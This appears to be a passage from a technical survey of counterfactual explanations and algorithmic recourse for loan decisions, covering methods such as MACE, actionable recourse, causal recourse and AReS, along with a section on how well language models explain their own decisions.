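The fixed features, such as age, keep their original values and also influence which records count as realistic under the decoder. The search needs only the model's outputs, but the method also requires an autoencoder trained on a good sample of the population. If the autoencoder represents a small group badly, its suggestions for that group may be unrealistic. The smallest shift in the latent space may not be the smallest change to the person's record.

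Pawelczyk and colleagues measured the difficulty of reaching a counterfactual by how far a person would have to move in the population's ranking on each feature. In their invented example, raising monthly income from $2,500 to $10,000 moves someone from the 40th percentile to the 95th, while raising savings from $200 to $600 moves them only from the 45th to the 65th. In their experiments, counterfactuals that stayed close to real data were harder to reach by this measure.

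Even a realistic record may be impossible to reach from a particular starting point. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, September 2026) adds rules about how features depend on one another. It trains an autoencoder to produce counterfactuals directly, penalising large changes, many changes, isolated records and violations of two kinds of rule. Experts supply the hard rules, for example that age cannot fall and that more education requires a higher age. The soft rules come from an algorithm that infers from the data which features influence which.

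Markou and colleagues report that FCx matched the best existing methods on four public datasets while guaranteeing feasibility. The guarantee covers only what the rules specify. The education rule requires a person to get older but doesn't specify by how much, so a doctorate after one year would satisfy it. Training also applies the rules as penalties, which discourage violations but don't rule them out. Because training uses the model's predictions to correct the autoencoder, FCx as described needs more than the occasional query that C-CHVAE makes.

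### Asking a logic solver

Unlike these methods, MACE can prove that no closer counterfactual exists, up to a chosen precision. Karimi, Barthe, Balle and Valera introduced it in *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decisions* (2019). MACE translates the model into a logical formula and adds the desired decision, any limits on what may change, and a maximum distance. A program called a solver then either finds a record that meets all these conditions or proves that there is none.

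For Ana, the solver checks whether any record has income + 2 × savings − debt of at least 50 and a total change, divided by the spreads, of at most D. It finds no such record for D = 0.5 or 0.75, at least one for 0.875, none for 0.8125 and at least one for 0.844. These five checks narrow the smallest possible change to between 0.81 and 0.84, and the true value is 0.83. Further checks can narrow the range as much as the user wants.

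MACE works on many kinds of model because they can be written as formulas. Each path through a decision tree is a list of conditions, a forest combines many such lists, and a common type of neural network consists of weighted sums and simple either/or choices. The word "model-agnostic" in the paper's title refers to this range. MACE needs the complete model, so someone who can only submit cases and read the outputs cannot use it. It makes no queries, but the solver's running time can grow exponentially with the size of the model, and it may be unable to handle a large network.

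### Properties that cannot hold together

Better search would not remove every limitation, because some desirable properties of counterfactual explanation methods are incompatible. Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, define nine such properties and prove that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of them. Their theorems apply to any method that must work for every classifier with a finite number of possible inputs.

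A lender might approve applicants who have either a guarantor or a mortgage, but refuse those who have both or neither. An applicant with neither might be told that a guarantor would have got her the loan. This is true if the rest of her record stays the same, which Amgoud and Cooper call weak validity. Strong validity requires the stated values to change the decision whatever the rest of the record contains. "With a guarantor" and "with a guarantor and a mortgage" both fail this test, because the lender refuses applicants who have both. No statement that mentions only values she doesn't already have can pass. So no method can always give an answer while mentioning only new values and satisfying strong validity.

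A method that explains decisions for a whole population also can't guarantee all three of these properties: a non-empty answer, the same answer for everyone who received the same decision, and only values that are new to each of them. In the example, one refused applicant has both a guarantor and a mortgage and another has neither. Every possible value already applies to one of them, so no value is new to both. The result applies to explanations that state target values. An instruction such as "add £5,000 to your savings" instead describes a change, which can be new to everybody.

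Amgoud and Cooper also show that their properties lead to five types of counterfactual. Nearly all existing methods produce only one type, a set of new values that would change the decision for one record. Other types identify which of the record's current values the decision depends on, as in "had it not been hot, the answer would not have been the beach". None of the nine properties concerns distance, so the theorems don't determine which valid counterfactual is closest.

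### Language models explaining their own decisions

A language model can also write counterfactuals for its own decisions. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested whether such counterfactuals were true and whether their changes were as small as possible. They gave seven models three prediction tasks with two to four features each. One task was to use a house's floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors to predict whether it cost more than $1.5 million.

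Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could collect a model's decision on every one. These decisions gave them the model's whole decision boundary and the closest counterfactual for each input. They then prompted the model to alter each input so that its own decision would change, first without mentioning size and then with an instruction to make the smallest change that would work. The table gives the results for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. Overshoot is the extra distance beyond the closest counterfactual, averaged over valid answers, on a scale where 1 is the greatest distance between any two inputs.

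| Task | Valid, size not mentioned | Overshoot | Valid, smallest change requested | Overshoot | Exactly the smallest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 49.6% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40.3% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 31.8% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

The last three columns show the results when models were asked for the smallest change. Without that request, o3 often gave extreme answers. When it had to turn a cheaper house into one worth over $1.5 million, it chose the largest house available 46% of the time, which changes the decision but reveals little about where the boundary lies. When asked for the smallest change, it usually stopped short of the boundary. The other models had the same problem. Across all seven models and three tasks, 14.9% of answers to that request were exactly right, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

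Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause of the invalid answers. In all 1,000 trials, o3 identified the closest of four alternatives, so arithmetic was not its main problem. They also reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid answers stayed invalid under every wording, so an unstable boundary was not the main problem either. In 30 reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek-R1 70B, they found no attempt to predict what the model itself would decide. Explicitly telling it to do so raised validity on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%.

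Results on text tasks are more favourable. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked ten open models to make minimal edits to film reviews and to short passages from a reasoning test so that the models' own classifications would change. On film reviews with the basic prompt, the success rate rose from 3% for a model with 1 billion adjustable weights to 94% for one with 72 billion. Across all the tests, the success rate was about 12 percentage points higher for each doubling in model size. Asking a model to list the important words first usually made the edits smaller and closer to what people considered relevant, but did not consistently raise the success rate.

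These results don't contradict Mayne and colleagues' findings. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" can move a review well past the decision boundary while leaving most of its words unchanged. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Mayne and colleagues could check for smaller edits because their tables were small, but doing the same for text would mean searching a vast number of possible texts.

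Both studies used models released in 2024 or early 2025, so their percentages may not apply to the models of late 2026. Work on newer models suggests that their explanations contain information about their behaviour. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), other models predicted how a model would answer an altered question, and they did better when given that model's own explanation than when given one from a different model. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave, but gave different reasons. All five predicting models were right when they used each model's own reasons and wrong when they used the other's. This is an easier test than Mayne and colleagues', because an explanation can help predict an answer without locating the boundary exactly.

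Mayne and colleagues suspected that models were poor at predicting themselves because ordinary training doesn't reward it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes training two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, using recorded effects of such edits. Both improved substantially, including on a kind of test they had not trained on, in which the prompt contained a planted hint. Predicting the effect of a given edit is still easier than finding the smallest edit that changes the answer, but a model that reliably predicts such effects could check its own suggestions before offering them. Until then, anyone with access to the model can check a suggested counterfactual by submitting it as a new case.

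## From the nearest input to an action a person can take, 2019 to 2021

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, started from the changes a person can make rather than the nearest record that would be approved. Their tools let a lender check, before using a model, whether everyone the model would refuse has recourse.

### The cheapest permitted action

For a person with the record x, their method solves this problem:

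minimise over a: cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = approval and a ∈ A(x)

The action a lists a change for each feature, and A(x) contains every action open to that person. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and can add or drop only whole credit cards. The solution to the problem is the least demanding action that wins approval, and if there is no solution, the person has no recourse.

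Suppose each of the three applicants can repay all their debt but can't raise their income by more than 10% or their savings by more than £2,000. Because the lender's model is linear, a person gets their best possible score by moving every feature to its most favourable limit. Ana can reach 54 and Cara 57.5, but Ben can reach only 36.8, so he has no recourse.

This shortcut stops working when permitted changes depend on one another, for example when a person can change only one of two features. Ustun and colleagues therefore used integer programming, which finds the best combination of discrete choices. They divided each feature's permitted changes into a grid, calculated in advance how difficult each change would be, and had a solver pick one value per feature. In their tests, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest action for a person or prove that there was none.

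A linear model that uses only changeable features gives everyone recourse, as long as it approves somebody and people can change those features to any value that occurs. Including one unchangeable feature can leave some people without recourse. A model can technically give everyone recourse while requiring some people to raise their income from $50,000 to $1 million, so an audit also has to measure how difficult the required changes are.

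Ustun and colleagues measured cost in percentiles of the population:

cost = maxⱼ |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Qⱼ gives the share of people at or below a given value of feature j. If a person's lowest-cost action has a cost of 0.25, every action that would get them approved must move them by at least 25 percentiles on at least one feature. This makes the cost easy to interpret, but it is the same whether an action moves one feature by 25 percentiles or three.

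For advice to individuals, "Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" recommends a cost function that sums the changes across features and rises steeply near the top percentiles. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile has a cost of 0.69, compared with 0.11 for moving from the 50th to the 55th. To produce several options, the solver finds the lowest-cost action, excludes that combination of features and solves the problem again. In one example, a person whom the model refused credit could have been approved if their most recent card payment had been $790 instead of $0. A payment of $515 and one more month with a zero balance would also have been enough.

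### Credit audits

The first audit used records of 30,000 credit-card holders. Ustun and colleagues trained nine models to predict default, varying only a penalty that makes a model rely on fewer features. Developers routinely adjust this penalty, and here it had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on recourse. With a small penalty, every refused person had recourse. As the penalty grew, more people had none, because the models dropped features those people could have changed. Among people who still had recourse, the median cost of recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39.

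The model with the lowest test error left some people without recourse, although other models that were nearly as accurate provided it to everyone. The obstacle was a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A developer could replace it with a feature recording recent defaults, which a person can eventually clear.

In another audit, Ustun and colleagues studied young adults, who often have too little credit history to appear in a lender's data. They trained one model on 112,500 borrowers and another on the same data without the 14,380 borrowers under 35, and set both to approve 10% of people. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. A developer who tested the second model only on older borrowers would not have seen the problem.

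The recommended changes are less reassuring than the costs of recourse. The model trained on all ages gives a positive weight to payments that were 60 to 89 days late, so one recommendation for a 28-year-old is to go from no such payments to one. In a third audit, on German loans, several options include getting a telephone. The solver worked correctly, since both changes were permitted and both raised the score. Ustun and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wins approval without becoming better able to repay may end up defaulting on the loan. They suggest offering only actions that are likely to improve the true outcome as well as the prediction, which requires knowing what causes people to repay.

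### What the advice takes for granted

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, identified several assumptions that must hold for such advice to be useful, and that its advocates rarely defend.

One assumption behind counterfactual explanations is that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. "Increase your income" might mean finding a better job, working longer hours or waiting for a raise. A new job resets the applicant's length of employment, so if the lender also considers that, she may reach the stated income and still be refused. If she waits for a raise, her length of employment grows in the meantime, and she may need less income than the lender said. She may not know that length of employment matters, because a short explanation leaves out most features. Ustun and colleagues suggest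 listing the features that must not change, or recommending a larger change than necessary to leave a margin. A more complete approach is to model how actions affect features, which Karimi and colleagues attempted a few months later.

Advice of this kind also assumes that the spread of the data can show how much change in one feature is equivalent to a given change in another. A year in a job might equal $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's, so the two lenders would give the same applicant different advice. The usual response is to ask an expert or the applicant how hard each change would be. Beretta describes an interactive tool that lets people edit their own records and see how the decision changes, so that they can judge the effort for themselves. Barocas and colleagues doubted that people could state all their constraints in advance, and pointed out that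 letting them explore freely can reveal the model.

A third assumption is that the decision has nothing to do with the rest of the person's life. Someone planning to take a job with better health insurance will not stay in the current one to build a longer employment record for a lender. Offering several different options helps, because the applicant can choose among them using knowledge the lender lacks. Otherwise, to give advice that respects her choices, the lender would have to invade her privacy by finding out about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox.

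The remaining assumptions concern the model. Advice may fail if the lender retrains the model before the person reapplies, which is why Wachter and colleagues wanted lenders to treat an explanation as a promise. It may also fail if increasing a helpful feature too much can hurt the applicant, as when a model scores people with five years in a job lower than those with two to four. Developers can prevent the second problem by constraining the model during training.

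Finally, most methods treat the decision as a yes or no, but a loan also has an interest rate. Telling applicants how to qualify for an expensive loan is little help if they want a cheap one, and a lender that picks the target rate could pick the one it profits from most. Applicants could name their own target rate, but Barocas and colleagues found no rule that would make lenders ask for it.

They also raised a problem with limiting advice to things people can change. If a refusal depended mostly on race, an explanation that mentions only income may persuade the applicant that she controlled the outcome. Even if that explanation gives her the most useful advice, it can hide her best grounds for a complaint.

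### When one change causes another

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, turned the point about interacting features into a formal objection. They argued that a counterfactual gives the feature values a person needs to reach, but when the person acts to change one feature, others can change too.

In one example, a person earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, and the lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the two increases together are enough for approval. When each change is divided by the feature's range, the raise is about half as large a change as adding $5,000 to the balance directly.

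For Ana, suppose that each extra £1,000 of income adds £200 to her savings. Her score then rises by 1 for the income and 0.4 for the savings, so she needs about £7,140 more income rather than £10,000. If each extra £1,000 instead adds £500 of debt, perhaps because she moves somewhere more expensive, £10,000 raises her score only to 45, and she needs £20,000. Advice that ignores these causal effects therefore overstates the income she needs in the first case and understates it in the second.

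With a known causal model, the calculation has three steps. Say that savings follow this equation, in thousands of pounds:

savings = 0.2 × income + u

The term u stands for everything else that affects a person's savings.

1. **Abduction.** Work out u from the person's record. Ana has an income of 40 and savings of 3, so her u is −5. She saves less than the equation alone would suggest.
2. **Action.** Set the features she acts on to their new values. Here, income becomes 47.14.
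3. **Prediction.** Recalculate everything that depends on them, keeping u the same. Her savings become 0.2 × 47.14 − 5 = 4.43, and her score is 47.14 + 8.86 − 6 = 50.

The search then looks for the cheapest action whose predicted result wins approval. In general, with equations of this kind, a feature that the person acts on takes its chosen value, and any other feature changes by

fᵢ(new values of its causes) − fᵢ(old values of its causes)

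This makes it possible to distinguish features a person can change directly from those that change only in response to other features, which earlier methods could not do. A credit score, for example, responds to salary and savings, but nobody can change it directly. An action can either add to a feature or fix its value. If Ana borrows £1,000 from her family and puts it in the bank, the money adds to whatever she saves from her income. If she instead fixes her savings at a chosen level, a later raise no longer increases them.

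Karimi and colleagues proved that making the changes in a nearest counterfactual is guaranteed to produce the counterfactual record only if the changed features don't affect other features. They also proved that, if the causal model is right, the easiest action under their method never takes more effort than following the nearest counterfactual.

They measured the difference on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man, the non-causal method's advice was to wait six years. The causal method's advice was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the loan from 24 months to 22. Across 50 refused people, the non-causal advice required 39% more effort on average with a logistic regression and 65% more with a decision tree. Their theorem rules out the non-causal advice requiring less effort, so the test could show only how large the gap was. The test also depended on causal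 equations that they estimated by fitting straight lines to the data, and nobody in it acted on the advice.

### What is possible without a causal model

Karimi and colleagues accept that the true causal model is rarely known. Beretta describes the difficulty as a ladder of three kinds of prediction. Predicting from data requires the fewest assumptions. Predicting the effect of an action requires knowing which features influence which, and predicting what would happen to one person also requires the equations that describe those influences. These additional assumptions often cannot be tested with data.

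*Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), a follow-up, handles uncertain equations with a probabilistic approach, searching for an action that is likely to work. For example, a lender might know only that each extra £1,000 of income adds between £100 and £300 to Ana's savings. She then needs between £6,250 and £8,330 more income, depending on the true effect, so advice to aim for £8,330 works across the whole range. A lender who knows less has to build in a larger margin.

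Some newer methods learn the equations from data but need someone to supply the causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. Others check only plausibility, because a record that resembles real ones probably fits the dependencies among features. This is a weaker check: many people may earn £50,000 and have £3,000 in savings, but Ana can't infer from this what will happen to her own savings if she gets a raise.

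Wachter and colleagues counted it as an advantage that their explanations need no causal model. Karimi and colleagues don't dispute this for explanations, but they object to using the explanations as instructions. Doing so assumes either that features don't affect one another or that a person can change one and hold the others fixed without effort. The £10,000 figure for Ana is itself a causal prediction, because it assumes that extra income changes nothing else.

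They are right about advice, but a wrong causal model can do more harm than having none. If the lender tells Ana to earn £7,140 more because it expects her savings to grow, and they don't, she will score about 47 and be refused again. The simple advice, which gives a larger figure, would have worked, so a lender with little causal knowledge might do better to give that figure and state what has to stay the same.

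Someone who wants to contest a past decision doesn't need to predict the effects of their actions. But Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, doubt that counterfactuals help much with contesting decisions, because they are an inefficient way to find errors in the data or the computation. Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals of their own.

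### People who can never change the outcome

The method of Ustun and colleagues could prove that a person had no recourse, but only if the model was linear. For other models, they considered fitting a linear approximation around the person's record. This might find an action that works, but failing to find one would not prove that none exists.

Kothari and colleagues, in *Prediction without Preclusion* (2023), extended such proofs to any model by reversing the procedure. They first construct the person's reachable set, which contains every record the person could attain under the limits on action, and then run the model on those records. The person has recourse if the model approves any of them; otherwise, the prediction is fixed.

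Under the earlier limits, Ben's income and savings can each rise by up to £2,000, and his debt can fall by up to £2,000. If these amounts change only in whole thousands of pounds, he has 27 reachable records, including his present one. The highest score among them is 36, which is too low for approval, so his refusal is fixed. Anyone who can submit these records to the lender's model could confirm this without seeing how it works, and could reuse them to test a replacement model.

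Reachable sets can be enormous, since ten features with ten possible values each give 10 billion records. Kothari and colleagues therefore begin with part of the set. One approved record in that part proves that the person has recourse. If there is none, the method abstains until it has constructed the full set. The answer also depends on the limits placed on how features can change. If Ben could in fact double his income but the limits ruled that out, a proof that he has no recourse would be correct under those limits but wrong about his actual options.

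*Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (2025) shows how an auditor can look for regions of the feature space in which everyone has a fixed prediction, instead of checking people one at a time.

Cheon, Friedler and Ustun applied the idea of reachable records to single features. Their responsiveness score for a feature is the share of a person's possible changes to it that would lead to approval. Suppose Ana could add £1,000 to £8,000 to her savings, in steps of £1,000. Only increases of at least £5,000 would get her approved, so savings score 4 out of 8, or 0.5. Income scores 0 if she can raise it by at most £4,000, and debt scores 0 because even clearing it is not enough. A notice that gave her income as the main reason for the refusal would describe the model accurately but would not help her get approved.

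This is how they found that most of the SHAP and LIME lists described earlier contained no feature that could win approval on its own. The score also gives some protection against models in which overshooting is harmful, because a feature with a score close to 1 works at almost any value the person is likely to reach, whereas a counterfactual is guaranteed to work at only one value. But the score treats all possible changes as equally likely, and a small raise is usually easier to get than a large one.

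### Individual limits and missing information

Most of these methods apply the same limits to everyone. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) ask people beforehand which features they cannot change (hard constraints) and how difficult it would be to change the rest (soft constraints). This requires much less personal information than the data collection that worried Barocas and colleagues.

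Budde and colleagues used simulated loan applicants to test how much hard constraints matter. The applicants had four features that people can generally change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. Each applicant could change all four, or only three, two or one chosen at random. The researchers searched exhaustively, using the true causal equations, for actions leading to realistic records, meaning records at least as common in the data as the applicant's own. They also used a faster neural network, iCARMA, which treated realism as a preference rather than a requirement.

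| Features each person could change | Success rate, exhaustive search | Success rate, iCARMA | Realistic results, iCARMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 83.6% | 25.8% |

The exhaustive search's success rate fell from 95.9% to 22.0% even though it used the true equations, so better causal knowledge would not have prevented the drop. With one changeable feature, only about a quarter of the network's results were realistic, although it appears to do much better than the search. The average cost of successful actions hardly rose in either column, so an audit that reported only cost would miss most of the problem.

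Soft constraints caused fewer problems. When simulated people ranked the four features by difficulty, the success rate of the exhaustive search stayed at 95.9%. But the search still recommended that 39% to 49% of people change the feature they had ranked hardest, depending on how heavily it weighted the rankings, compared with 61% when it ignored them. That advice is useless to someone who cannot change the feature at all, so the questions have to separate "difficult" from "impossible".

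The applicants and their preferences were invented, and real constraints are unlikely to be random. For example, people who cannot raise their income may also be unable to save. Budde and colleagues found that constraints that differ by group can create or widen gaps in recourse, and suggest that governments or other institutions may have to share the burden. They assume that people report their limits truthfully, but admit that offering outside help could encourage people to exaggerate.

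A lender may also give advice before it has the whole record. Suppose it has not yet asked Ana about her debt and treats it as zero. Her score is then 46, and the lender advises her to earn £4,000 more. If she follows that advice and the lender learns that she owes £6,000, her score will be 44.

*Explanations-Driven Active Feature Acquisition for Algorithmic Recourse* (Galwaduge and Samarabandu, 2026) presents EDFA, a method for choosing which fact to ask for next. EDFA looks for facts that are likely to open up new ways to change the decision, relative to the cost of obtaining them. It considers only the Markov blanket, a set of features that, once known, makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. On German credit data, EDFA used an average of 2 of the 20 features, while three existing methods used 15 to 16. On home-equity credit data, it used 4 of 22, while the other methods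 used about 18. Its accuracy was comparable to theirs.

Much of that saving comes from restricting the search to the blanket, which contained only 2 features in the German data and 5 in the home-equity data. Galwaduge and Samarabandu themselves set the cost of obtaining each fact. They also treated every feature in the blanket as changeable unless it was sensitive, so people may be unable to carry out some of the recourse they counted.

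EDFA can also estimate when early advice is safe to give. It uses past cases to find how confident the model must be for at most a chosen share of early advice, such as 20%, to fail once the full record is available. This guarantee holds with 95% confidence for applicants as a group, provided new applicants resemble past ones, but it does not show whether Ana's own advice will fail.

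## The first summary of recourse for a whole population, 2020

Explanations of single decisions don't give a manager the overview needed to decide whether to put a model into service. The audits that Ustun and colleagues ran could show how many people had no recourse and how difficult recourse was for the rest, but not what changes people would typically need to make. In 2020, Rawal and Lakkaraju published the first method for producing such an overview, Actionable Recourse Summaries (AReS), which produces a short list of rules for the whole affected population.

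### One increase for everyone, or two

Suppose the manager wants a summary for Ana, Ben and Cara that mentions only income. Ana needs £10,000 more, Ben £22,000 and Cara £1,000. The cost of a summary here is the average increase it recommends, in thousands of pounds.

| Summary | Who wins approval | Average increase |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone earns 10 more | Ana and Cara | 10 |
| Everyone earns 22 more | All three | 22 |
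| People with incomes below 35 earn 22 more, others 10 more | All three | 14 |
| Each person earns exactly what they need | All three | 11 |

A single increase has to be large enough for the person furthest from approval, or that person stays refused. Two increases lower the average from 22 to 14, although Cara still has to earn £9,000 more than she needs for approval. More rules would bring the average closer to 11, but a separate rule for each person would recreate the long list that the manager couldn't read.

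Averaging the individual answers doesn't work either. The average is £11,000, and a rise of that size would leave Ben £11,000 short. The rival method in the AReS user study produced its summaries by averaging.

### The form of the rules

An AReS rule has three parts. An outer "if" picks out a subgroup, an inner "if" describes the present values of some features, and a "then" gives new values for those same features. This is the summary that Rawal and Lakkaraju printed for a neural network trained on German credit data:

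| Subgroup | Present record | New values |
|---|---|---|
| Men who are not foreign workers | Missed payments, critical loans | No critical loans |
| Men who are not foreign workers | Unemployed, critical loans, no guarantor | No critical loans, has a guarantor |
| Men who are foreign workers | Unskilled job, at most one year in it | Skilled job, at least four years in it |
| Men who are foreign workers | Unemployed, no guarantor, no co-applicant | Employed, has a guarantor and a co-applicant |
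| Women | Unmarried, doesn't own a house | Married, owns a house |
| Women | Employed, has a guarantor, no co-applicant | Has a co-applicant |

A manager might notice that an unemployed foreign man has to change three things, while an unemployed man who is not a foreign worker has to change only two. That difference would be a reason to look further, but it doesn't establish that the model treats foreign workers worse, because the two rules start from different records. The printed example also omits the rules' success rates, although Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend showing one beside each rule.

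The nested form comes from an earlier system for describing what a model decides. Lakkaraju and Caruana (2017), in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, used it to summarise a neural network that diagnosed depression. Each of their rules ended in a diagnosis, whereas each rule in AReS ends in a change. A reviewer of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper asked why the rules needed two levels, since one longer "if" could contain every condition. Lakkaraju and Caruana had already acknowledged that nested rules can't express anything that flat ones can't. They nested the rules because this gives shorter descriptions for the same accuracy and lets a user choose the features that define the subgroups. A loan manager worried about foreign workers can make AReS use only foreign-worker status in the outer "if".

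AReS gives each person the advice from the rule they match, or no advice if they match none. If a person matches several rules, AReS uses the one with the highest success rate among the people it applies to. In *Optimal Recourse Summaries via Bi-Objective Decision Tree Learning*, Chatzis, Liartis and colleagues (2026) criticise AReS because some people can get several actions and others none. Getting several actions was rarely a problem in the original tests, where only 0.5% to 1.5% of people matched more than one rule.

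AReS rules give target values rather than increases. The single rule "if income is below £50,000, then income is £50,000" would get Ana, Ben and Cara approved with an average increase of £12,300, less than the two-rule summary in the first table requires. The rule works only because Ana's savings and debt cancel out in the lender's formula, as do Ben's. If Ben owed another £1,000, an income of £50,000 wouldn't be enough for him.

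### Where the candidate rules come from

AReS first divides numerical features into ranges, such as incomes from £40,000 to £50,000. It then uses apriori, a standard algorithm for frequent-itemset mining, to list every combination of conditions that at least a chosen share of people meet.

With a threshold of two-thirds, "income from £40,000 to £50,000" qualifies because it describes Ana and Cara. "Savings of at least £2,000" also qualifies, as does the combination of the two. "Income from £20,000 to £30,000" fails because it describes only Ben. A combination can't be more common than any of its parts, so apriori can skip every combination that includes Ben's income range.

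This makes the listing manageable, but it removes conditions that are rare in the data. No AReS rule in this example could include Ben's income range, although he is the furthest from approval. In a real dataset, a small minority could fall below the threshold in the same way, so no rule could use it as a subgroup. Lowering the threshold keeps more of these conditions but makes the list longer. If the user doesn't choose the subgroups, AReS draws all three parts of a rule from this list, so n combinations can produce up to n³ candidate rules, and a list ten times as long could produce a thousand times as many.

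### What the search rewards

AReS chooses a set of rules R from the candidates by solving this problem:

maximise over R: λ₁f₁(R) + λ₂f₂(R) + λ₃f₃(R) + λ₄f₄(R)

The λs are weights, and the four terms are:

- **Correctness, f₁:** a constant minus the number of people for whom a rule's advice fails, added up over the rules.
- **Coverage, f₂:** the number of affected people who match at least one rule.
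- **Feature cost, f₃:** a constant minus the total cost of the features that the rules change. This cost depends on the feature but not on the amount.
- **Size of change, f₄:** a constant minus the total number of steps in the changes. Moving to the next range of a number counts as one step, and so does switching from one category to another.

The constants keep the terms nonnegative, as the search procedure requires. AReS also limits the number of rules, the number of conditions in a rule's two "if" parts, and the number of subgroups. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2022), which reimplemented AReS and found it slow, gives these limits as 20, 7 and 10.

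Another reviewer of Rawal and Lakkaraju's paper asked why AReS needs two cost terms when most earlier work had one. AReS adds the two terms instead of multiplying them, so an extra step in a feature that is very hard to change adds only as much to the total as an extra step in an easy one.

A larger problem is that both terms are summed over rules, not people. With the increases in the first table, telling everyone to earn £22,000 more is one rule, with a total change of 22. The two-rule summary has a total change of 22 + 10 = 32 and also counts the feature cost of income twice. Both summaries get all three people approved, so an objective of this form favours the single increase, even though it requires people to earn £8,000 more on average than the two-rule summary does. The objective favours short summaries with small changes, which isn't the same as making recourse easy for the population.

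Rawal and Lakkaraju set the weights by trial on 5% of each dataset. They started every weight at 100 and lowered each in turn while holding the others fixed. They stopped when the summary covered fewer than 95% of people, when more than 2% matched several rules, or when the advice failed for more than 15% of the people the model had refused. On the German credit data, 5% is only 50 people, some of whom the model had approved.

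### Turning comparisons into costs

The feature costs in f₃ have to come from somewhere. Experts would struggle to say how many times harder it is to raise an income than to close a bank account, but they can probably say which is harder. AReS therefore takes answers to questions of that kind and converts them to numbers with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons:

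probability that feature i is harder to change than feature j = exp(βᵢ) ÷ (exp(βᵢ) + exp(βⱼ))

Here βᵢ is the cost of changing feature i. If three of four experts say that income is harder to change than savings, the probability is 0.75 and the cost of changing income must exceed that of changing savings by ln 3, or about 1.1. The model allows experts to disagree, and an even split gives the two features equal costs.

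Comparisons determine only the differences between costs, so whoever fits the model also has to choose the zero point, and that choice can change the advice. Suppose income has a cost of 1.1, and savings and debt have a cost of 0.3 each. Changing savings and debt together then has a cost of 0.6, less than changing income. Adding 1 to every cost fits the experts' answers equally well, but the pair then has a cost of 2.6 and income only 2.1.

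Ranking the features would avoid these numbers, but a ranking isn't enough to choose between options that change several features. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Learning Recourse Costs from Pairwise Feature Comparisons*, show this with an applicant who can either change the loan amount and wait until she is older, or change her address and income. They estimate the chance that the first option is easier by comparing each of its features with each feature in the second and averaging the four probabilities. If the ease of changing loan amount, address, income and age is in the ratio 10:3:2:1, the chance is 55%. If the ratio is 10:9:8:1, the ranking is the same but the chance drops to 32%, so the second option becomes better.

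The 2024 paper also replaces questions about single features with questions about whole options, because some questions about single features make no sense, such as whether race or national origin is harder to change. In simulations with 20 features, answers about whole options were enough to estimate how hard each feature is to change, but a program generated those answers.

Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025), in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, tried the approach with 41 participants. In each of 25 scenarios, participants imagined being refused a loan and chose between two ways to win approval. The researchers fitted a separate Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices. In a second session, participants chose between the option their own model rated easier and one that was closer to the original record by ordinary distance. They picked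 the option their model rated easier 80.2% of the time.

This supports learning costs from comparisons, but not using one set of costs for everybody, which is what AReS does. In a pilot with 20 other people, Choudhury and colleagues used the same weights for all participants, who chose the option with the lower weighted cost only 36% of the time. The researchers had made up those weights, so costs learned from a whole population might do better. But the participants also disagreed about which features were hardest to change. One ranked education first, and another ranked both employment type and credit score above it.

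Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS with simulated experts instead of real ones, drawing a random probability for every pair of features. The costs in their results therefore reflect random judgments about which features are hard to change, which may be one reason for the advice to get married. A low cost shows that AReS can find rules that avoid the features it has labelled hard to change, but not that people would find the advice easy to follow.

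### The search and its guarantee

Checking every possible set of up to 20 rules would take far too long. AReS uses a procedure called approximate local search, which Lee, Mirrokni and colleagues (2009) introduced in *Non-monotone Submodular Maximization under Matroid and Knapsack Constraints*:

1. Start with the single candidate rule that has the highest score.
2. Remove a rule if the score improves enough. Otherwise, add a rule if that improves the score enough, dropping up to three others to stay within the limits.
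3. When no such step is left, save the result, take its rules out of the candidate list and start again with what remains.
4. After four rounds, return the best of the four results.

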